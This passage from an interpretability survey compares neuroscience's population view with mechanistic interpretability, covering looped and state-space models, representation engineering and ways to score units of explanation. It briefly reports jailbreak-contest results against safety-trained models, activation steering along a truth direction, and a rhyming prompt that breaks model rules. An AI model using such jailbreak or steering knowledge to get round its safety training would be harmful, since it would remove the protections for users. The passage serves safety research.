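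*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) comes closer. In its tasks, the text records a state that changes with each move. The experimenters wrote a false state into the model's activity at the token for the current state, and the model applied the next move to the false state. The effect of this change depended on the move, so it had altered something the model computes from rather than just pushing the model towards one answer. However, the text spelled out the successive states, so it supplied the steps for the model.

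There is much less evidence from models trained on ordinary text. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched a large pretrained model for groups of features arranged like belief states, and found only one supported by both prediction and intervention tests.

### Models that repeat their layers

Looped models send their activity through the same block of layers several times before producing a token. The rule is the same on every pass, so depth really is time in these models. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) studied four of them in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*. In three, each layer in the block soon reaches its own fixed point, so the activity follows the same closed path on every pass. In the fourth, Ouro, the activity keeps drifting.

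The three models that settle also receive the original input again on every pass. Leaving out the nonlinear part, a one-dimensional version is

*x*′ = *ax* + *e*

where *e* is the input. If *a* is 0.5, each pass halves the effect of a push, and the activity settles at 2*e*, which depends only on the text. If *a* is 1, a push never fades and the activity grows by *e* on every pass. In three models that researchers had converted from ordinary transformers, the corresponding number was about 0.5.

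Blayney and colleagues then trained small models in which they set this number to values from 0.25 to 1, with at most 16 passes during training. When run for more than 16 passes, the stable models predicted text about as well as before, while the model set to 1 got worse. This test changed one property of the dynamics and almost nothing else in the design, which neuroscientists can rarely do.

Another test is to start the activity in different places. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025) introduced Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters that begins from a random state. The activity for a given token followed the same kind of path whatever the starting state. For many tokens it reached a fixed point, but for some it went into an orbit, as with the "3" in a maths question about a three-egg omelette, and for a few it drifted steadily in one direction.

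A model that didn't use its previous state would also pass this test. One failed training run of Huginn produced such a model, which predicted text no better with 32 passes than with one. The final model scored zero on school maths problems with one pass and about 35 per cent with 32, so it does build on its earlier states, even though the effect of its starting state fades.

A fixed point shows that the activity has stopped changing, but not how the model found its answer. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) prompted Huginn for the capital of the country famous for sushi. "Tokyo" was readable by the second or third pass and remained so through all 16, so the later passes seem to hold an answer already found. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) found little evidence of successive reasoning steps in Huginn's passes on arithmetic problems, though it could not rule them out. Some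 newer models are designed to have attractors. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) describes one, EqR, that learns dynamics whose stable states are solutions to the task.

Coconut, a method for reasoning in hidden states, feeds a model's activity back in as its next input instead of turning it into a word. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) sets out two tests of whether these states contain reasoning. One disturbs the states, and the other swaps them between questions. If the states contain reasoning, the answers should change. But if a state is an attractor, the model's activity should return to it after a small disturbance, so an unchanged answer could mean either that the state is stable or that the model doesn't use it. Swapping is more informative, because a state taken from another question should change the answer if the model uses it.

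### State-space models

State-space models bring back recurrence from token to token. Their "state" is a memory of fixed size that the model updates as it reads. *GHOST* (2026) describes how the best-known one, Mamba, makes its update depend on the input. In simplified form, each token multiplies the old memory by e^(*a*Δ) and adds something new, where *a* is a fixed negative number and the token determines Δ. If *a* is −1, the model keeps 99 per cent of the old memory when Δ is 0.01, but only 14 per cent when Δ is 2. The input changes the dynamics without changing any weights, as the context did in the network of Mante and colleagues.

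Each layer of a Mamba model has its own memory and weights, but together the layers follow the same rule at every token, so the recurrent theory applies to the model as a whole. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports that steering particular subspaces of Mamba's activity improved its performance. This is evidence that the subspaces matter, but it doesn't show whether the model uses them as a lasting memory.

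The push test from the mouse hypothalamus would suit Mamba better than a transformer. An experimenter could train Mamba to classify reviews as positive or negative, push its memory along the "positive" direction, and count how many neutral words it takes for the effect to fade. Unlike a transformer, Mamba cannot access the review's earlier words again, so if its memory returned to the earlier total, the dynamics would have to be responsible.

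## What can interpretability researchers infer from the neuroscience dispute?

Some interpretability researchers treat the history of neuroscience as a guide to where their own field should go. Andy Zou's talk *Improving AI Safety with Top-Down Interpretability* (2024) describes neuroscientists as "gradually moving" towards the Hopfieldian view and recommends a similar approach to AI models. A forum post, *Towards a Unified Interpretability of Artificial and Biological Neural Networks*, sees a "convergent evolution" in the two fields, from single neurons to abstract features to functional representations. Neither sets out the whole argument, which would go roughly like this:

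1. Neuroscientists used to explain behaviour by single neurons and now explain it by populations.
2. They changed because populations explain behaviour better.
3. Interpretability also began with single neurons and is on the same path.
4. Artificial networks resemble brains in the respects that made the change a good one.
5. Interpretability researchers should therefore put populations first.

### Two uneven histories

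The argument depends on a larger shift from single neurons to populations than neuroscientists have made. In their 2026 review of population geometry, Bayones and colleagues still call single-unit analyses indispensable for describing what cells respond to, how quickly they respond and how much they differ. They also consider it an open question how anatomical connections relate to population geometry.

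*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) credits large-scale recording with helping to make the population view popular. The view could still be right, since nobody could have measured shared noise with one electrode. But single-electrode recording had helped make the neuron doctrine popular in the same way, so popularity is weak evidence for either. Other new instruments have helped researchers study single cells, including the electron microscopy behind the fly's wiring diagram and the lasers that stimulate chosen neurons. Better recording has not yet produced the explanations people hoped for. Ba (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, writes that a mechanistic theory linking computation to intelligent behaviour "remains elusive".

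Interpretability researchers have also taken more than one approach. Sussillo and Barak analysed the state spaces of artificial networks several years before Olah and colleagues proposed in 2020 to trace every neuron. In 2026, after years of work on learned features, Arora and colleagues went back to neurons and found small circuits there. Knauer and colleagues built their tool for examining single neurons partly because the main existing tool centres on SAE features, which take a lot of computing power to find.

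Interpretability researchers would also draw different lessons from a different historical comparison. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, compare the field to psychology in the 1960s, when researchers stopped explaining behaviour only by stimulus and response and began to study mental representations. In that comparison, the outdated approach is to judge models by their inputs and outputs alone, and studying neurons, circuits or geometry all counts as modern.

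### The Hopfieldian case for representation engineering

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) made the most influential use of the parallel in *Representation Engineering*. They argued that the Sherringtonian view explains simple mechanisms but has struggled with complex phenomena, and that mechanistic interpretability would have the same trouble. They proposed starting from representations, meaning patterns of activity across many neurons, without first explaining how smaller parts produce them.

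Their basic method resembles a brain scan. To find a direction for truth, they give a model texts that range from false to true, ask it how true each one is, and record its activity. They then use principal component analysis to find a direction **v** along which the activity varies. The product **v** · **x** gives a truth score for any new activity vector **x**, and adding a multiple of **v** to the activity steers the model.

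On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the largest Llama 2 chat model chose the right answer 29.9 or 59.2 per cent of the time, depending on the scoring method. The answer with the highest truth score was right 66 to 70 per cent of the time, depending on the texts used to find the direction. For a smaller model, most of the gain disappeared under the more favourable scoring method. The model's own answers were right 50.3 per cent of the time, and those with the highest truth score were right 50 to 54 per cent of the time.

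So a direction across many neurons can carry information that the model's answers leave out. But the direction doesn't explain how the model computes what is true, or why it gives false answers. Zou and colleagues also warn that the first principal component can pick up superficial differences between the texts. In the earlier two-neuron example, the same weakness made the method keep alertness and discard the turn.

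Their argument against circuits is less convincing. They note that networks often keep working when entire layers are removed, and call this "incompatible with a purely circuit-based account of cognition". But GPT-2's circuit for choosing a name also keeps working without its main attention heads, because backup heads take over, and a good description of the circuit includes those backups. Networks also aren't always this robust, since disabling three neurons can make a model far larger than GPT-2 stop working.

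Representation engineering also uses only part of the Hopfieldian view. Barack and Krakauer treat a computation as a movement within or between spaces of activity. Researchers can measure activity along a fixed direction or push activity along it, but the direction does not describe any movement. When a concept lies along a curve, as the days of the week do, pushing activity in a straight line can take it through states that don't represent any day.

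The approach has had practical success. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) surveys many later methods for reading and controlling models. Zou describes training models to disrupt their own activity when it enters harmful states. In a public contest to make models break their safety rules, all 25 competing models failed within about an hour, while some of the models trained this way held out for at least a month. This is good evidence that population-level descriptions help control models, but weaker evidence that they explain them. Zou and colleagues themselves want research to continue from both the bottom up and the top down.

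### Where brains and models differ

Whether the argument from history works depends on why populations were useful in neuroscience, and on whether those reasons also apply to artificial networks.

| | Brains | Artificial networks | Effect on the analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | A sample of the cells | Every neuron, for any number of inputs | Weakens it |
| Noise | Cells vary from trial to trial, and share some of the variation | The same text gives essentially the same activity | Weakens it |
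| Mixed responses | Many cells respond to several variables | Many neurons are polysemantic | Strengthens it |
| Response to damage | Other tissue can take over | Other parts can take over | Strengthens it |
| Special axes | Each cell has its own threshold for spiking | Clear for MLP neurons, weak in the residual stream | Strengthens it in MLPs only |
| Repeating development | Nobody can grow the same brain twice | Researchers can rerun training with one change | Weakens it |

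Low-dimensional summaries help neuroscientists partly because they make up for unrecorded cells. A recording of a few hundred neurons misses most of a circuit, but it can reveal the main directions in which the whole population varies. Researchers can record every neuron in a model, so they need another reason to prefer populations. Chris Olah's essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) compares the human primary visual cortex, which has about 150 million neurons, with the early layers of InceptionV1, which have only about 1,000 distinct ones because the network reuses the same weights at every position in an image. A team can study each of those 1,000, and researchers in different places can study the same neuron. However, Llama 3.1 8B has 459,000 MLP neurons, which is already too many to study by hand.

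Artificial neural networks have no noise comparable to the brain's to average away, so the argument from shared noise doesn't apply to them. The argument from mixed selectivity still does, because it doesn't depend on whether the neurons are living or artificial.

Exact interventions let researchers test a proposed unit directly, without relying on the analogy with brains. But researchers cannot test every possible unit. The Transmitter cites proofs that, in the worst case, the number of interventions needed to understand a circuit fully grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Even the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small form 2¹⁴⁴ possible groups, or about 2 × 10⁴³. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe it as a paradox that researchers know every part of a network and can repeat any experiment perfectly,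 yet still do not understand the system.

The special axes also make it harder to choose one unit for a whole network. The boundaries between cells matter throughout the brain, but nothing in a transformer's residual stream corresponds to a cell. Researchers may therefore need to use neurons to explain one part of a transformer and directions to explain another. They would not expect this from a general move from neurons to populations.

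Researchers can retrain an artificial network, changing only its random starting weights, and check whether a unit recurs. Pagan and colleagues could compare rats, but the rats differed in more than their starting connections.

These differences also suggest that researchers could use artificial networks to learn about the study of brains. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, points out that neuroscientists have little evidence that their standard tools work, and proposes trying them on artificial networks. If a tool misleads researchers about a network they can check, they have less reason to trust it on a brain. According to an attendee's account, *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), Olah told neuroscientists at a 2026 conference that if nobody can understand language models, which are easier to study,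 there is little hope for brains. The attendee agreed, but thought Olah had misjudged an audience that was more interested in animals than in intelligent machines.

### The same label for different things

Even a close resemblance between brains and models can be misleading. In *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, Dipani and Murty (2026) looked for selective units in artificial networks using the standard tests that locate face, scene and body areas in human brain scans. They tested 35 networks, according to their conference abstract, *Category-selectivity in ANNs differs systematically from human fMRI responses*. Selective units appeared reliably in trained networks but not in untrained ones. However, the units' broader responses differed systematically from those of the brain areas. Some difference between a brain area and a single artificial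 unit would not be surprising, because a scan measures blood flow in tissue with many cells.

In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle found that units selective for faces, bodies, scenes and words emerged in networks trained on natural images without category labels. Removing each kind of unit damaged recognition in a different way. Brains and models can therefore both have face-selective units that serve a function, even though a detailed account of what drives those units in one would be wrong about the other.

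### Is detailed mechanism the wrong aim?

A more general argument for populations does not depend on brains. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that language models are complex systems, like the weather, which nobody forecasts by following molecules. A large model's weights can take up a terabyte, while an explanation a person can keep in mind might take up a kilobyte, a billion times less. They think such a short explanation would leave out the edge cases, where the risks often lie. The essay instead recommends the approach in *Representation Engineering*, a paper Hendrycks co-wrote.

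Zou compares the aim to the gas law, which relates pressure, volume and temperature without reference to molecules. The law works because almost every arrangement of molecules with the same volume and temperature produces the same pressure. The rank-one network described earlier has a similar guarantee, because one variable follows its own equation regardless of the detailed wiring. Nobody has shown that honesty in a language model follows such a law.

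The objection about edge cases also counts against representation engineering, because a single direction usually leaves out even more than a circuit does. A reader raised it against *Interpretability through two lenses*, an essay that argues for seeking general laws like those of physics. If one rhyming sentence can get a model to break its rules, a variable that averages over millions of parameters will probably miss it.

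Hendrycks and Hiscott also wrote that the returns from interpretability had been "roughly nonexistent". Later in 2025, Gao and colleagues used a circuit to predict that a model would close long nested lists wrongly, and it did. But their model was small and the task narrow, so critics can still fairly say that detailed explanations cover very little of what large models do.

### Borrowing the questions

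Hu and colleagues treat the history of neuroscience as a warning rather than a forecast for interpretability. In their account, neuroscientists made progress by splitting a broad question, such as how the brain recognises objects, into narrower ones. They asked what information the activity represents, how it is organised, how it changes from stage to stage and how other areas read it out. The best unit of explanation can differ between these questions, so using populations to answer one doesn't rule out using single neurons to answer another.

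They propose five principles for inferring mechanisms, plus a preliminary one about measurement. The question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" illustrates what each principle would require.

| Principle | Question about the Dallas example |
|---|---|
| 0. Every inference depends on the measurement | Does removing the Texas features give the same picture as replacing them with California's? |
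| 1. The unit is a hypothesis | Do neurons, features or a subspace best account for the "Texas" step? |
| 2. Represented information may go unused | Does changing "Texas" change the answer? |
| 3. Having an effect is not the same as having a role | Does putting in California produce "Sacramento", or just any wrong answer? |
| 4. Roles must fit together | How do "Texas" and "say a capital" combine, and what does the direct route from Dallas to Austin add? |
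| 5. Look for what stays the same, then reconsider the unit | Do the same steps appear for other states and in retrained models? |

Researchers can take the questions in any order, and answering the last may lead them to choose a different unit. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly consistent across training and model size while the components carrying it out changed. The algorithm is then the better unit for a general explanation, although someone repairing a particular model would still need to know the components.

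In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) had earlier complained that interpretability researchers often choose a unit of analysis because earlier work used it. They suggest choosing parts that match the operations the system must perform according to a theory. For example, theorists had long supposed that the brain must cut speech into segments, and neuroscientists made progress in explaining how it does so by studying the oscillations of groups of neurons rather than their detailed wiring.

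They also call for severe tests, which a claim about a mechanism would probably fail if the mechanism were absent. The circuit search that found 30 nodes for a nonsense task does not meet this standard. Since it could succeed when there was no real mechanism to find, its success on a sensible task is weak evidence of one.

*Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (He et al., 2024) recommends studying several levels at once, following David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves, the algorithm it uses and the parts that carry out the algorithm. Population geometry suits comparisons between algorithms because it ignores most details of the parts, while neurons and attention heads belong to the level of the parts. Separating the levels removes only some of the conflict between neurons and populations as units of explanation. The paper describes the algorithm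 as the hardest level to determine, since several algorithms can fit the same behaviour and activity.

### How to compare the units

These frameworks include no method for scoring competing units. Their advice suggests four measures, but the comparison would be fair only if researchers applied them to the same behaviour in the same model.

**Prediction of unseen interventions.** The Transmitter describes a causal explanation as a prediction that still holds when someone interferes with the system. Researchers should test an explanation on interventions and texts they didn't use to find the unit, because a low-dimensional summary can fit familiar data and fail on new data. They should also choose interventions for which rival accounts predict different results. In the earlier example of self-repair, removing only the name movers would expose an account that left out the backup heads, but removing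 both groups would not, because every account would predict the same loss. Each account should also be tested on its rivals' units. A researcher who favours a curve should have to predict the effect of silencing a neuron, and one who favours neurons should have to predict the effect of pushing activity along the curve.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that an explanation should match the model's intermediate activity as well as its output, because different algorithms can produce the same output.

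**Length of description.** A copy of the weights would predict every intervention perfectly and explain nothing. A standard remedy is to add up two lengths:

total length = length of the explanation + length of the corrections it needs

A vague explanation is short but needs many corrections, which listing all the weights would avoid at enormous length. Units also differ in how much space it takes to specify them. Picking out one of Llama 3.1 8B's 459,000 MLP neurons takes about 19 bits, so a list of 200 takes less than half a kilobyte. A direction in its residual stream has 4,096 coordinates and takes about 8 kilobytes at 16 bits per coordinate. Naming a feature from a dictionary of 131,000 takes only 17 bits, but the dictionary itself takes up about a gigabyte. Features therefore save space only if the same dictionary is used to explain many behaviours. These figures leave out the description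 of what each unit does, which may be longer for a polysemantic neuron. Length is also only a rough guide to how easy an explanation is to understand. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe, compressing a file doesn't necessarily make it easier to understand.

A unit that reappears when researchers retrain the model or the SAE with a different seed is less likely to be an accident of one run. Researchers need to correct for size when they make this comparison, since large subspaces overlap a good deal by chance. If a feature changes when only the SAE's seed changes, the method is in doubt, because the model has stayed the same. But if it changes when the model's seed changes, the two models may work differently, as individual rats did in Pagan and colleagues' study, and the explanation could still be right about one of them.

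An explanation may be accurate for a few chosen prompts and useless for the rest. Vilas et al. recommend testing explanations on the varied ways that people phrase their requests. He et al. suggest predicting a layer's activity from the features researchers already know about, to measure how much those features leave unexplained. However, the size of the unexplained part is only a rough guide to its importance, as the gaps in SAE dictionaries showed. A more direct test would be to count the prompts for which an explanation correctly predicts what the model does, with rare and dangerous cases counted separately. If one prompt in 10,000 gets a model to break its safety rules, an explanation could be right for 99.99 per cent of prompts and still miss every one of these failures.
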